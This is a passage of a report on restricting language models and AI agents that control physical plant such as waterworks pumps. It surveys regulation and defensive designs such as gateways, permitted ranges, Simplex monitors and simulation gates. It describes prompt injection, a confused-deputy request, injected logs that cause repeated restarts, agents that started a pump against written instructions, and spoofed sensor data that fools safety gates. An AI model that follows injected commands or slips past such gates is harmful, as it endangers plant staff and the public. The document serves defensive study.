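The fullest official advice on AI in control systems is the December 2025 guidance by the Australian Cyber Security Centre, CISA and seven other agencies from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It has four principles:

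1. Understand AI, including its risks, how to develop it securely and what staff need to know.
2. Consider whether AI suits the plant, given the business case, the data, the vendors and the existing equipment.
3. Establish governance, and test the system before and after it enters service.
4. Build in human oversight and ways to fail safely.

The agencies advise owners to check whether an established technology would do the job before they choose AI. Their fictional example is a system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The owner sets targets in advance, including 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, and requires that false alarms be rare. A waterworks considering AI for its pumps might find that the PLC already fills the tank well enough.

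The guidance places language models mostly at Purdue levels 4 and 5, as a description of typical practice rather than a rule. But the agencies also recommend designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI system, so that the system has no permanent connection into the OT network. Letting a model start a pump conflicts with this advice, because the model needs a way to send commands into that network.

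The guidance tells owners to limit active control of OT by AI "without a human in the loop", because of safety concerns and delays. The agencies warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where AI changes control logic, owners should add safety thresholds, independent sensor readings or other points at which a person can intervene. They should also ensure the process can return to conventional automation or manual operation. At the waterworks, that could mean switching the PLC back to automatic if the agent stops responding.

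The agencies' strongest statement is that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because it may not be reliable enough for critical decisions and can invent plausible but false information. In this document, "safety" means functional safety, so the statement clearly applies to a model that replaces the level switch. It applies less clearly to operating decisions, such as when to run the pumps or whether to switch the PLC to manual, although these can also cause harm.

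Some of the advice concerns contracts. Owners should ask vendors which AI features a product contains, where the models run and whether the product works without a constant internet connection. Operators should be able to turn off AI features. Vendors should also tell customers if they find signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Several of the product announcements described earlier leave at least one of these questions unanswered.

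The guidance also advises owners not to share sensitive data with AI models, especially those hosted by outside companies. It prioritizes protecting network diagrams, logic diagrams and safety information, because they stay useful to attackers for years. This advice conflicts with using an assistant that relies on the same material, although running the model on site makes the conflict easier to manage.

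Logs should record the AI under a different identity from any person or other machine. If the waterworks gave its agent a separate account, an investigator could at least tell whether the agent or the engineer had started a pump.

The guidance is voluntary and creates no legal duties. The agencies also acknowledge that international technical standards for AI mostly concern office IT, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards OT requires. They point owners to three documents from ETSI, a European standards body:

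- TS 104 223 sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems.
- TR 104 128 is a guide to cybersecurity for AI models and systems.
- TR 104 048 covers the security of the data supply chain.

Buyers can use these documents to question an AI supplier, but the agencies advise owners to judge how well such standards apply to operational technology (OT). A supplier might meet the baseline requirements and still have no evidence of how its model affects physical equipment such as pumps.

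### Advice on agents and zero trust in 2026

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, is stricter about agents. It advises organisations to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems. The low-risk condition could allow an agent that drafts a shift report but would exclude one that can switch the waterworks' PLC to manual. The document mainly concerns IT and refers readers to the December principles for governance in OT.

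Even for low-risk tasks, the agencies want each agent to have its own cryptographic identity and only the permissions it needs. Software should check those permissions at every request, not just when the agent starts. The agent shouldn't be able to change its own permissions or write to the logs.

These rules address the confused deputy problem, in which someone uses a trusted program to do things they couldn't do themselves. If an office worker with no SCADA account asks the waterworks' agent to start pump 2, a connector that checks only the agent's permissions will accept the request. The connector also needs to check the worker's permissions.

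The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend having several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, with a person also approving high-stakes ones. Approval by several agents has the same weakness as a vote between similar models, and human approval has the problems described earlier. However, the guidance also calls for hard limits, isolation and a way to reverse actions.

ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes the document's conclusion, which puts resilience, reversibility and containing risk ahead of efficiency. At the waterworks, an agent's change to the stop level would be easy to reverse before the next fill, but not after the tank had overflowed.

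Much of the zero-trust guide that CISA and its partners published in April 2026 applies to connectors, though the guide isn't specifically about AI. It recommends separate read and write permissions for individual data points in PLCs. It also recommends that, where possible, remote users get special access only when they need it and for a limited time. For example, a connector could have permission to write for an hour of planned maintenance and then lose it automatically.

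The guide also advises against connecting the login systems of IT and OT. An assistant that let staff use their office accounts to send commands to SCADA would create such a connection, and an attacker with a stolen office password might then be able to start a pump.

CISA warns that applying IT-style zero trust to all OT is neither reasonable nor feasible. Operators always need emergency access, and old equipment may not support individual permissions. For example, plain Modbus doesn't distinguish between users, so the waterworks would have to enforce the connector's limits in a device or program in front of the PLC.

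According to the guide, changes in OT should pass engineering, safety, operational and maintenance reviews, with a full backup before and after each change. An AI-written PLC program would need the same reviews as one written by an engineer. A cloud provider that updates its model every few weeks could easily release updates faster than the plant can review them, so the plant needs to be able to stay on a fixed version.

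### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classifies AI as high-risk if its provider intends it as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, in road traffic or in critical digital infrastructure. The Act permits these systems, but providers must manage risks, document the systems, keep logs and design them for human oversight. Organisations that use the systems must follow the provider's instructions and assign competent people to supervise them.

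These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cooley. Systems on the market by then can stay on sale without meeting the duties unless their design changes significantly. It is unclear whether replacing one language model with another would count as such a change.

Cooley gives a later date, 2 August 2030, for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, which could matter to municipal waterworks. The original Act set 2 August 2030 as the final deadline for systems already on the market, so a public utility planning to buy a new system should get legal advice before relying on that date.

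The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if it is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used only for non-safety aspects of assistance, optimisation or automation doesn't qualify, but a system whose failure would endanger health and safety does, even if its maker calls it an optimisation tool.

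The definition can be difficult to apply. An agent that schedules pumps to save electricity may be a safety component if a mistake could leave a hospital without water, even though its maker could say that it only optimises costs. The waterworks would have to consider whether the PLC and other safeguards would prevent that loss of supply.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of draft examples, offers some help:

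| High-risk in the draft | Not high-risk in the draft |
|---|---|
| AI used as a pressure sensor in a drinking-water system | AI that predicts maintenance needs on a gas pipeline |
| AI that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdown | AI that warns grid operators of a likely outage, as one of several safeguards |
| AI that adjusts traffic lights in response to traffic | AI that analyses traffic but doesn't change how it is managed |
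| AI that translates between a transport control centre and drivers | An assistant that predicts energy use |

In most of these examples, the classification depends on whether the AI directly protects people or equipment and whether the infrastructure could operate safely without it. The translation tool shows that an AI system can be high-risk even if it produces only words, so a control-room chatbot isn't exempt just because it has no write access.

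The examples don't settle every case. Under another entry, detecting anomalies in grid data isn't high-risk if a human operator checks them, which is hard to distinguish from the high-risk version in the table. An alarm assistant could fit either description. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, an analysis by the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald, calls the category a "narrow gateway", so many assistants will probably fall outside it.

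The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) also states that the guidelines aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A vendor that relies on one of their examples therefore takes some legal risk.

### EU cybersecurity law

The Cyber Resilience Act covers companies that sell connected hardware or software in the EU, which would normally include the seller of a SCADA connector. From 11 December 2027, they must deliver products with secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities, and normally provide security updates for at least five years. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to give authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product.

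It is unclear how these rules apply to prompt injection, which no developer has fully eliminated. If a particular text reliably makes a connector start pumps, a regulator might treat that as a vulnerability. The same rule would be harder to apply to a model's general tendency to follow some malicious instructions.

The Cyber Resilience Act also covers a manufacturer's own cloud services if the product needs them to work. A model that the customer obtains separately from an AI provider may not count as part of the product, and free open-source connectors that nobody offers commercially are generally exempt. Under the European Union's amendment, a product covered by both this law and the AI Act satisfies the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems if it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's conditions.

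The EU's NIS2 directive, which member states implement through national law, covers medium-sized and large organisations, and some smaller ones, in sectors such as energy, drinking water and waste water. These operators must control access, plan for continuity and manage cyber risks, including those from suppliers. They must give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours. Senior managers must approve the security measures and can be liable for failures.

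NIS2 has no specific rule on AI that controls equipment. An operator that connected an AI agent to its pumps would still have to include the AI provider in its assessment of suppliers. If an injected command cut off a town's water, the operator would probably have to report it like any other serious cyberattack.

### US federal and state law

The United States appears to have no general federal law on whether AI may control infrastructure, but rules for individual sectors apply. Since 2021, the Transportation Security Administration has required operators of the most important pipelines, through security directives, to separate IT from OT so that the pipeline can keep running if attackers break into the office network. Federal rules also require nuclear plants to protect their safety systems from cyberattack.

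Water systems have fewer obligations. A 2018 law requires those serving more than 3,300 people to assess risks to their electronic and automated systems every five years, but it doesn't require specific security controls. A water system that added an agent with write access would have to consider the agent in its next assessment, but wouldn't need permission to install it.

Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 requires organisations that use AI to control critical infrastructure, wholly or partly, to have a reasonable risk management policy that considers a recognised framework, such as NIST's. A 2024 California law requires the state's emergency services office to analyse the threats that generative AI poses to infrastructure.

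### Would any of these rules keep an agent away from the pumps?

As of December 2026, a small waterworks in most places could probably give an agent write access to its control system without breaking any law written for AI. General duties to supply safe water and protect workers would still apply. The table shows how each set of rules treats a language model that sends commands.

| Rules | Legal force | Treatment of a model that sends commands |
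|---|---|---|
| IEC 62443 | Voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires it | Silent on language models; general security conditions apply |
| NIST SP 800-82 | Voluntary for private utilities | Silent on language models; general security conditions apply |
| NERC CIP | Binding on the high-voltage grid | No specific ban; strict conditions on site, and no practical route for major control systems in the cloud |
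| Joint guidance, December 2025 | Voluntary | Advises against safety decisions and against other control without a human in the loop |
| Agent guidance, May 2026 | Voluntary | Advises against anything except low-risk, non-sensitive tasks |
| Zero-trust guide, April 2026 | Voluntary | No specific rule; recommends narrow, temporary permissions |
| EU AI Act | Binding, with high-risk duties from December 2027 | Permits it, with conditions if the model is a safety component |
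| Cyber Resilience Act | Binding on manufacturers, with most duties from December 2027 | No specific ban; the product must meet general security requirements |
| NIS2 | Binding on covered operators through national law | Silent on AI control; the operator must manage the risk |
| Montana's Right to Compute Act | Binding in Montana | Permits it with a risk management policy |

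## How can limits be built into the system instead of written in the prompt?

A waterworks can write its limits in the model's instructions or build them into software and equipment that the model can't change. The model processes an instruction such as "never fill the tank above 90%" along with everything else in its context, and may not follow it. In veganmosfet's second test, the agent was given written instructions to prefer read-only commands, but all six models switched on the pump. A program or switch outside the model can stop the pumps regardless of what the model generates.

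### A rule in the prompt and a rule in a program

*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Qianxue Xia, 2026) compared the two approaches on a simulated electricity network whose operator caps how much power solar panels may feed in. Agents running on Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 handled requests to raise those caps, and raising them could push the voltage above its limit. Some cases included false solar data, and others had a mistake in the network's records.

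| How the agents were limited | Unsafe requests that ended in a violation, out of 330 |
|---|---|
| No added rule | 8 |
| A checking procedure in the prompt | 8 |
| A separate program, or gate, that could block the decision | 1 |

The gate also used more precise tests than the prompt described, so enforcement doesn't explain the whole difference. Most violations under the written procedure passed the procedure's own checks, which were too coarse to detect the mistakes in the records.

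In a further experiment, Haiku and Sonnet could call the gate's own checker as a tool. Haiku used it in 93% of episodes and Sonnet in all of them. Making the check compulsory didn't reduce violations, because the checker itself had missed nearly all the remaining ones. A simple script that never called the checker caused 72 violations when the check was optional and none when it was compulsory, although it then got nothing done. A built-in limit therefore protects a plant from a model that skips the check, but not from violations that the check misses.

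### From the office to the pump

The outermost limit is a one-way gateway, also called a data diode. In a typical design, an optical fibre runs from a transmitter on the plant's side to a receiver on the office side, and no fibre runs back. The receiver can't acknowledge messages, so software on the office side rebuilds a copy of the historian from whatever arrives, and the model queries that copy. This is the strictest way to follow the official advice to push data out.

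A simpler option is a connector with no write tools. Tatsoft's FrameworX has separate switches for alarm tools, historian tools and custom tools, and a master switch for all of them. An assistant that explains alarms would need only the alarm and historian tools.

The connector's SCADA account should also be read-only, in case somebody steals the login or mistakenly adds a write tool. This works only if the connector's computer can't reach the PLC directly, because plain Modbus has no accounts.

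If the agent's job does require writing, engineers can list the few tags it may change and set limits for each. For the waterworks, the list might look like this:

| Command | Permitted values | Other limits |
|---|---|---|
| Change the stop level | 75% to 88% | At most 5 points at a time, once an hour |
| Run one or both pumps in manual mode | 1 to 30 minutes | At most 4 starts an hour |

The list leaves out the mode tag, so the agent can't switch the PLC to manual. The 88% ceiling would also catch some sign errors, such as a request for 90% when the operator wanted 80%.

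Limits on single commands can miss harm that builds up. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an injected log entry that makes an agent keep restarting a service. Each restart is permitted, but the service stays down. Repeated starts could similarly overheat a pump's motor, which is why the list above also limits starts per hour.

Du and colleagues' software adds limits on totals for each task, such as the number of actions. In four sets of tests on general-purpose agents, it cut the attackers' success rate from 38.7% to 16.5% in the hardest set and to at most 1.4% in the others. Some of its limits are soft. When an agent exceeds the usual number of actions for a task, the software prompts it to reconsider and then raises the threshold by half. For pump starts, a plant would need a fixed limit instead.

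For commands with larger consequences, the connector can require approval on the HMI instead of in the chat window. It should build the approval request from the command itself, for example "tank 1 stop level: 85% to 88%", and show the current level and the PLC's mode beside it. A summary written by the model might leave out one of these details.

The approval should cover only that exact command. In Qianxue Xia's experiment, the checker issued a digital token tied to the settings it had verified. In the compulsory mode, the network ignored a token issued for different settings. At the waterworks, a similar token would prevent an agent from using approval for a stop level of 80% to set 88%. The token should expire after a minute or two, because the water level keeps changing.

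Limits in the PLC's program apply to every command, whether it comes from an agent, an intruder or an operator. Engineers could program the PLC to stop the pumps at 92% even in manual, and to return to automatic if the level falls to 35%. The second rule would refill a tank that somebody left in manual. A model can't change these rules unless it can load a new program, so an agent that writes PLC code shouldn't also be able to install it. The last limit is the level switch at 95%, which works without the PLC or the network.

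### The Simplex design

A list of permitted values doesn't account for the state of the tank. Running both pumps for 20 minutes is fine when the tank is at 45% but not when it is at 70%. To distinguish these cases, software has to predict what the command will do.

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described a general design for this in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) summarises the design, called Simplex, as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) lists its three parts:

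- a high-performance controller that nobody can guarantee to be safe
- a simple, trusted controller that can bring the system back to safety
- a monitor that decides which of them is in charge

Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* explains the idea with two programs that sort a list. One is slow but has been proved correct, and the other is fast but unproven. The system runs the fast program and checks that its output is in order, which is much easier than proving the program correct. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long, the system uses the slow one.

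Sha's rule is to check whether a control command would keep the system within a region from which the trusted controller can recover, because often nobody can check whether the command is the best one. The monitor rejects any command that might take the system outside that region and allows the rest, even those that may not be good.

Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main flight controller and a simpler one based on the control laws of the older 747. The main controller should keep the aircraft within the range the simpler one can handle.

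At the waterworks, the agent is the untrusted controller, the PLC's automatic mode is the trusted one, and a short program between the connector and the PLC is the monitor. Suppose the PLC is in manual mode, the tank is at 70% and the agent proposes to run both pumps for 20 minutes. The monitor calculates:

70% + (2 points a minute × 20 minutes) = 110%

The monitor's limit is 90%, so it rejects the command. The longest run it would allow is 10 minutes. Because the command was on the permitted list, without the monitor the pumps would have run until one of the later limits stopped them.

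The calculation is cautious because it leaves out the water customers use, which would make the real level rise more slowly. A check that the tank won't run empty would have to assume heavy use instead.

The monitor also has to refuse a command with no end time, such as "start both pumps", because it has no duration to put into the formula and the agent could lose its connection before stopping the pumps. When a command includes a run time, the monitor should pass it to the PLC, which can then stop the pumps by itself. The monitor should keep checking the level during the run. If the level reaches 88% and is still rising, the monitor can return the PLC to automatic, and the PLC will stop the pumps because the level is above 85%.

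Sha sets three conditions for such a design. Faults in the complex part must not be able to corrupt the simple part, the simple part must run in time, and it must work correctly despite those faults. The waterworks therefore shouldn't run the monitor on the agent's computer or let the agent edit the monitor's limits.

A cautious monitor can make the agent less useful. For example, a limit of 80% would prevent the agent from completing a normal fill to 85%. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, address this problem for mobile robots with a system that calculates the safe region for current conditions and chooses among several trusted controllers. The system stayed safe when they introduced faults.

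Simplex suits language models because engineers have to verify only the monitor and the trusted controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex as a practical addition to testing, because engineers still cannot fully verify realistic systems that contain learned components.

### Testing a proposal in a simulation

A monitor can check a tank with one line of arithmetic, but in a power grid or a chemical reactor, one change affects many values, so the monitor needs a simulation or digital twin of the plant. Some published grid agents lack a separate check of this kind. In a comparison by Rojas and colleagues, one relies on the simulator's output without a final check, and two others have only partial checks.

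*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) compared a simulation check with simpler checks on a small model of a power grid. The agent's side of the system had no login for the equipment, so every command had to go through a gate that checked it. In 500 simulated attacks, a random generator used in place of a language model produced 421 unsafe commands.

| Check | Unsafe commands released, out of 421 |
|---|---|
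| None | 421 |
| Types and ranges | 421 |
| Filter for suspicious text | 210 |
| Simulation of the result | 0 |

The range check caught none of the unsafe commands because every command had a valid form and permitted values. For example, opening a power line is a normal command, but it can overload the remaining lines. The simulation's perfect score is less impressive than it looks because Rafy used the same simulation to decide which commands were unsafe.

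Vyas and colleagues used a similar check on plans from the recovery agents they timed. If a plan failed in simulation, the model was given the reasons and tried again. After a set number of failed attempts, a conventional fallback took over.

On a simulated mixing unit, GPT-4.1-mini recovered from a fault in all 50 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 41. On a simulated reactor, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 28 of 30 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 23. A reactor run counted as a failure if the fallback took over, even though the plant may have kept working.

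Feedback from the simulation helped with some mistakes but not others. When the reactor's cooling valve stuck nearly closed, GPT-4.1-mini found an acceptable plan in all ten runs, usually after about two corrections. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in four, and feedback never led it from a bad first plan to an acceptable one. The gate kept the bad plans from reaching the reactor, but the plant still needed another way to recover. Both models are old, and newer ones might need a fallback less often.

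A similar check can cover changes to how a controller behaves. In *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) had a language model adjust the controller of a machine that moves material between rollers. Each adjustment had to keep the motors' force and its rate of change within limits, improve performance in simulation, and still work if the simulation's figures were somewhat wrong.

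The model's changes cut the average error in the material's tension from 2.4 to 1.0 newtons, compared with 1.6 for a conventional controller. Li and colleagues deliberately gave the safety check a simulation whose figures were 8% to 50% off. But the machine being controlled was also simulated, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work with worn rollers or a faulty sensor.

A simulation doesn't capture every danger. Suppose a technician is repairing pump 2 and the agent proposes to run it for five minutes. The simulation predicts a safe level, but running the pump could injure the technician. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) therefore also checks a proposed action against the available evidence, the plant's procedures and the agent's authority. An action that fails any one check is ineligible, and "hold" or "escalate" can be the right answer. The framework is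 for evaluating models before use, and Misra and colleagues haven't yet published results for any model.

### When the simulation has the wrong data

A simulation can approve a dangerous command if its model of the plant is wrong. In Rafy's test, errors of up to 20% in the measured loads led the check to accept 5.63% of unsafe commands. When the power lines' actual capacity was 20% lower than in the simulation, the check accepted 30.09%.

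Deliberately false data is worse. Qianxue Xia tested gates on 1,654 requests that would bring the voltage close to its limit. An attacker who controlled the data from the solar panels could give both the agent and the gate a voltage reading lower than the true one. An ordinary simulation gate then approved 95% of the unsafe requests, even though it included a test for bad data.

Adding an extra safety margin of 1% worked poorly, because the gate still approved 22% of the unsafe requests and rejected every safe one. It worked better to add the predicted rise to readings from a few customers' electricity meters, which the attacker didn't control. This gate approved 3.1% of unsafe requests, or 20% when the attacker adapted to it. It also rejected 22% of the safe requests, all of which were within 1% of the limit.

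The gate has to let the independent reading override the suspect data. When Xia instead combined the same meter readings with the solar data in a single estimate, the false data still dominated. At a comparable rate of false alarms, the gate approved about 32% of unsafe requests using the combined estimate, compared with 8% using the direct check.

The tank has the same weakness if its level sensor sticks at 70% while the true level is 85%. The monitor would approve running both pumps for 7.5 minutes because it predicts a final level of 85%, but the true level would rise toward 100%. If a second sensor reads 85%, the monitor can add the predicted rise of 15 points to that reading and refuse the run.

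Xia's gate can also try a quarter or half of a change and compare the result with the prediction. When the records placed a solar unit on the wrong one of the network's three phases, this trial and the meter readings together cut unsafe approvals from 42% to 12%. At the waterworks, the monitor could run both pumps for one minute and check that the level rises by 2 points. A stuck sensor would show no rise, and the monitor would stop the run.

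### What gets past each limit

| Limit | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| One-way gateway | Bad advice that an operator follows |
| Connector with no write tools | A stolen login that has write access |
| Read-only SCADA account | A command sent straight to the PLC |
| Permitted tags and ranges | A wrong but permitted value, such as a stop level of 87% instead of 83% |
| Approval on the HMI | A wrong command that the operator approves |
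| Monitor or simulation | A harmful command that looks safe because of a wrong reading or a missing hazard |
| Limits in the PLC | An event that the engineers didn't foresee |
| Level switch | Any hazard except overflow |

None of these limits can detect a problem that the model fails to report. Suppose a waterworks pump breaks down overnight and the assistant's summary for the morning shift doesn't mention it. The filters have no command to block, and the tank keeps emptying. The waterworks still needs an ordinary low-water alarm that works independently of the assistant. Staff can also test the assistant by replaying past faults and counting how many it reports.

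### Cost, older equipment and fallback

The simplest limits mostly involve configuration. An engineer may need little time to remove write tools and make an account read-only, while a one-way gateway needs special hardware and a second copy of the historian. Safeguards become much more expensive once a model can write to the control system, because it then needs permitted ranges, command approval and a simulation, none of which are necessary for an assistant that only gives advice.

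Running a check takes little time. Rafy's took a median of 0.18 milliseconds, although on a very small grid. Building an accurate simulation and updating it whenever the plant changes is much more work. Vyas and colleagues note that the plant information their system needs is often scattered across documents that software can't easily use, and Yuchen Xia lists the Stuttgart system's dependence on precise digital models as a limitation. Operators also have to deal with each safe command that the gate rejects.

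A filter can enforce read-only access to an older PLC that uses plain Modbus by letting the connector's computer send only function codes 1 to 4, which read values without changing them. The PLC itself needs no change. If engineers can't safely modify the PLC's program, they could wire a timer into the pump's electrical circuit to limit how long each run lasts.

A plant also has to keep working when the model fails, or when the owner withdraws it after an incident or a bad update. In FrameworX, a failed request to the model returns an error, and the software doesn't retry automatically. The customer's script controls what happens next, so somebody has to write and test that part.

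At the waterworks, the fallback is the PLC's automatic mode. If the PLC loses contact with the monitor, it should finish or stop any timed run and return to automatic. It should also restore its normal settings, because a stop level of 75% chosen by the agent would otherwise stay in place. The design by Li and colleagues archives controller settings that have worked, so that engineers can reload them.

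Staff can test the fallback by disconnecting the model during an ordinary shift. They should check that the stop level is back at 85%, the next fill starts at 40% and the alarms still sound.

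## How far should the role of language models be restricted?

The evidence supports letting language models read plant data and advise operators. Write access should cover only a few changes that staff can undo and that other equipment keeps within safe limits. The people who protect, regulate and sell control systems disagree, with views ranging from keeping models away from the live plant to letting them run parts of it.

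### Four positions

The strictest position is that a model should work only on data exported from the plant. At the waterworks, it could explain last month's alarms but not tonight's. The joint guidance of December 2025 tends towards this position, and the NSA, one of the agencies behind it, advises owners to push data to a separate AI system "where appropriate". The main argument is that if no path leads into a plant, neither an intruder nor a faulty model can send it a command. Rob Demain, who runs the British security company e2e-assure, also says of AI in general in Industrial News' *CISA sets AI red lines for OT* that "we are far from being able to secure it in IT, let alone OT".

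A second position lets the model read live data and give advice, while a person sends every command. Robert M. Lee, the chief executive of Dragos, comes close to this position. In *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution* (Dragos, 2026), he writes that machine learning for forecasting and modelling carried some risk but wasn't particularly concerning, because people kept direct control of critical decisions. He is more worried about AI that makes the decisions itself, which some battery farms, wind farms and mines are now considering or trying.

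In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Lee (2026) asks companies to test AI as rigorously as they test control systems, monitor their OT networks and stay able to operate without AI, but doesn't call for a ban. Dragos sells OT network monitoring.

Under the third position, the model may write to the control system once a person approves. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners do not rule this out, since they advise limiting active control by AI only where no human is in the loop. They add that taking part in decisions keeps operators in practice for emergencies. According to Control Global's *Honeywell charts Automation, AI-driven future at 50th anniversary user group*, Honeywell's chief executive, Vimal Kapur, told customers in June 2026 that human oversight and decision-making would remain essential, particularly in refineries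 and chemical plants.

In the same week, Honeywell argued for the fourth position, that AI should act alone within fixed bounds. Jim Masso, who heads its process automation business, said that Experion Cognition "brings autonomous control rooms into production". Honeywell's main argument is that experienced operators are retiring and agents would let newer staff run a plant with a veteran's knowledge.

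Kapur's and Masso's statements are compatible if people set the bounds and the software acts within them. But a customer would need to know which decisions stay with the operator. An article in ManufacturingTomorrow describes a workflow in which AI "analyzes, recommends and acts" while humans validate and escalate. This workflow fits the third position if humans validate before the AI acts, and the fourth if they validate afterwards.

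The OT Cyber Coalition is hard to place on this scale because its November report is mainly about defence. Drawing on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, the coalition asks the US government to strengthen basic security, support AI-enabled cyber defences in OT and prepare for disruption. A utility could take all of these measures without letting a model control equipment such as pumps.

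### The argument for restriction

The case for keeping models from sending commands rests on four premises:

1. The harm is physical and may be irreversible.
2. Testing can't put a reliable ceiling on a model's errors or on attackers' success.
3. Human review catches only some bad commands.
4. A simpler tool can often do the job.

When all four are true of a command, letting a model send it would benefit the plant little and may do a lot of harm. But for some commands, at least one of the four isn't true.

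Many commands do no lasting physical damage, and doing nothing can also cause harm. If an agent lowers the waterworks' stop level from 85% to 80%, the next fill ends two and a half minutes sooner. If the agent has no permission to act, a tank might run empty while the only operator on duty deals with a burst main. These are good reasons not to ban all write access, but weak reasons to allow commands such as changing a chemical dose, where wrongly dosed water may reach customers before anybody notices. Engineers therefore have to judge each command separately.

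Nobody has measured the error rates of language models or operators to the standard of a safety function, yet plants let operators start pumps. People also fall for fraudulent emails. But operators' mistakes differ from one control room to the next, while every copy of a model has the same weaknesses. If 500 waterworks use the same assistant, a text that makes it start a pump at one may work at many of the others.

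A better objection is that engineers don't need to predict the model's behaviour if other equipment limits its effects. The level switch protects against overflow but not against an empty tank, so engineers still need to predict whether the model could empty the tank until they add a device to prevent it.

The premise that human review is imperfect counts against letting a model advise operators as well as against letting it act with their approval, since an operator who believes a wrong summary can start the wrong pump by hand. It can even be an argument for removing the person. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that operators at Google's data centres found an AI system's recommendations useful but said that carrying them out took too much effort and supervision. Google then let the system act directly, within limits.

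Advice has one advantage over approval. To follow it, the operator has to go to the HMI, which shows the tank's level and the PLC's mode, and so has another chance to notice a mistake. The plant still needs limits that don't depend on anyone noticing.

Simpler tools have failed to solve some problems. In Alhazmi's simulated chemical plant, a simple script prevented every trip but was much worse than the language models at diagnosing faults. The argument that simpler tools are enough is therefore much stronger for sending commands than for diagnosing faults, which favours using the model as an adviser.

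### Learned controllers that already run plants

Some plants have let AI send commands for years, but the AI wasn't a language model. Google's cooling system is an early example. DeepMind and Google's 2016 version gave recommendations, and by 2018 its successor was changing the settings itself.

Every five minutes, the system took readings from thousands of sensors and predicted how possible actions would affect energy use. It discarded any action that would break a safety constraint or in which it had low confidence. The data centre's own control system then checked the chosen action against a separate set of limits. Operators could return to conventional control at any time.

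Gamble and Gao report that energy efficiency was 12% better than the historical baseline at launch and around 30% better nine months later. Google had restricted the system to a narrow range of settings, accepting smaller savings as a result.

DeepMind and Google then worked with Trane, a maker of building controls, to try a similar method in other companies' buildings. They used reinforcement learning, which trains software to choose the actions that earn the best score over time, in this case for using less energy. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports that the researchers alternated daily between the learned controller and Trane's conventional one at two sites. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points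 out that these were two field experiments and not a lasting rollout.

Luo and colleagues distinguish between limits on actions, which software can guarantee, and limits on future readings, which it can only predict. At the waterworks, a program can guarantee that no command runs the pumps for more than 30 minutes, but it can only predict the resulting water level. The buildings could tolerate small violations because a room that is briefly too warm does little harm, but many industrial processes tolerate less deviation.

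The longest record comes from a Japanese chemical plant owned by ENEOS Materials, where operators had been adjusting two valves on a purification tower about every 15 minutes. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026), an article sponsored by the controller's maker, Yokogawa, describes how the company handed over the job in stages:

1. Engineers built a simulator from plant data and trained the controller on it.
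2. They reviewed its behaviour, and went back to training if they couldn't explain an action or its energy benefit was unclear.
3. For six months, operators checked its recommendations and entered the accepted ones by hand.
4. The controller then took over the valves within rule-based limits, while the existing alarms and safety systems stayed active.

In early 2022, the controller ran for 35 days without a manual takeover or any off-specification product. Over the following year, it used about 40% less steam than manual control. ENEOS agreed to adopt it officially after the field test (Yokogawa, 2023), and it has run for more than four years. Yokogawa has since installed several such controllers at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia to control acid gas removal directly (Yokogawa, 2025). *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) lists other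 uses, such as tuning gas turbines and cooling telecoms equipment.

These cases show that a plant can benefit from a controller that nobody has fully verified, but not that such a controller could replace a safety system. Even four years without a failure is far short of the 34 years needed to demonstrate the lowest SIL by operating time alone. Yoshiro Sakura, the ENEOS manager who presented the project, said that the AI "was never the only safety barrier".

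The ENEOS controller's record is also weak evidence about language models, because the controller has one job and a fixed set of outputs. Controllers of this kind work on measurements, so an attacker could mislead one with false readings but couldn't give it instructions in an email. Engineers could restrict a language model in the same way, by giving it only numbers and letting it set only two valves. But it would lose the abilities that make a language model useful, and a smaller controller trained for the job would probably be faster and easier to test.

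Sakura said ENEOS didn't want to replace conventional control where it already worked well. By that standard, the waterworks has no reason to let any kind of AI control its normal filling cycle.

### Would better models remove the problem?

Better models will probably make mistakes less often, but the number of wrong commands also depends on how many commands a plant lets the model send. At a 4% error rate, 25 commands a day produce one mistake a day on average. If the error rate falls to 0.1% and the plant responds by letting the model send 1,000 commands a day, the average is still one mistake a day.

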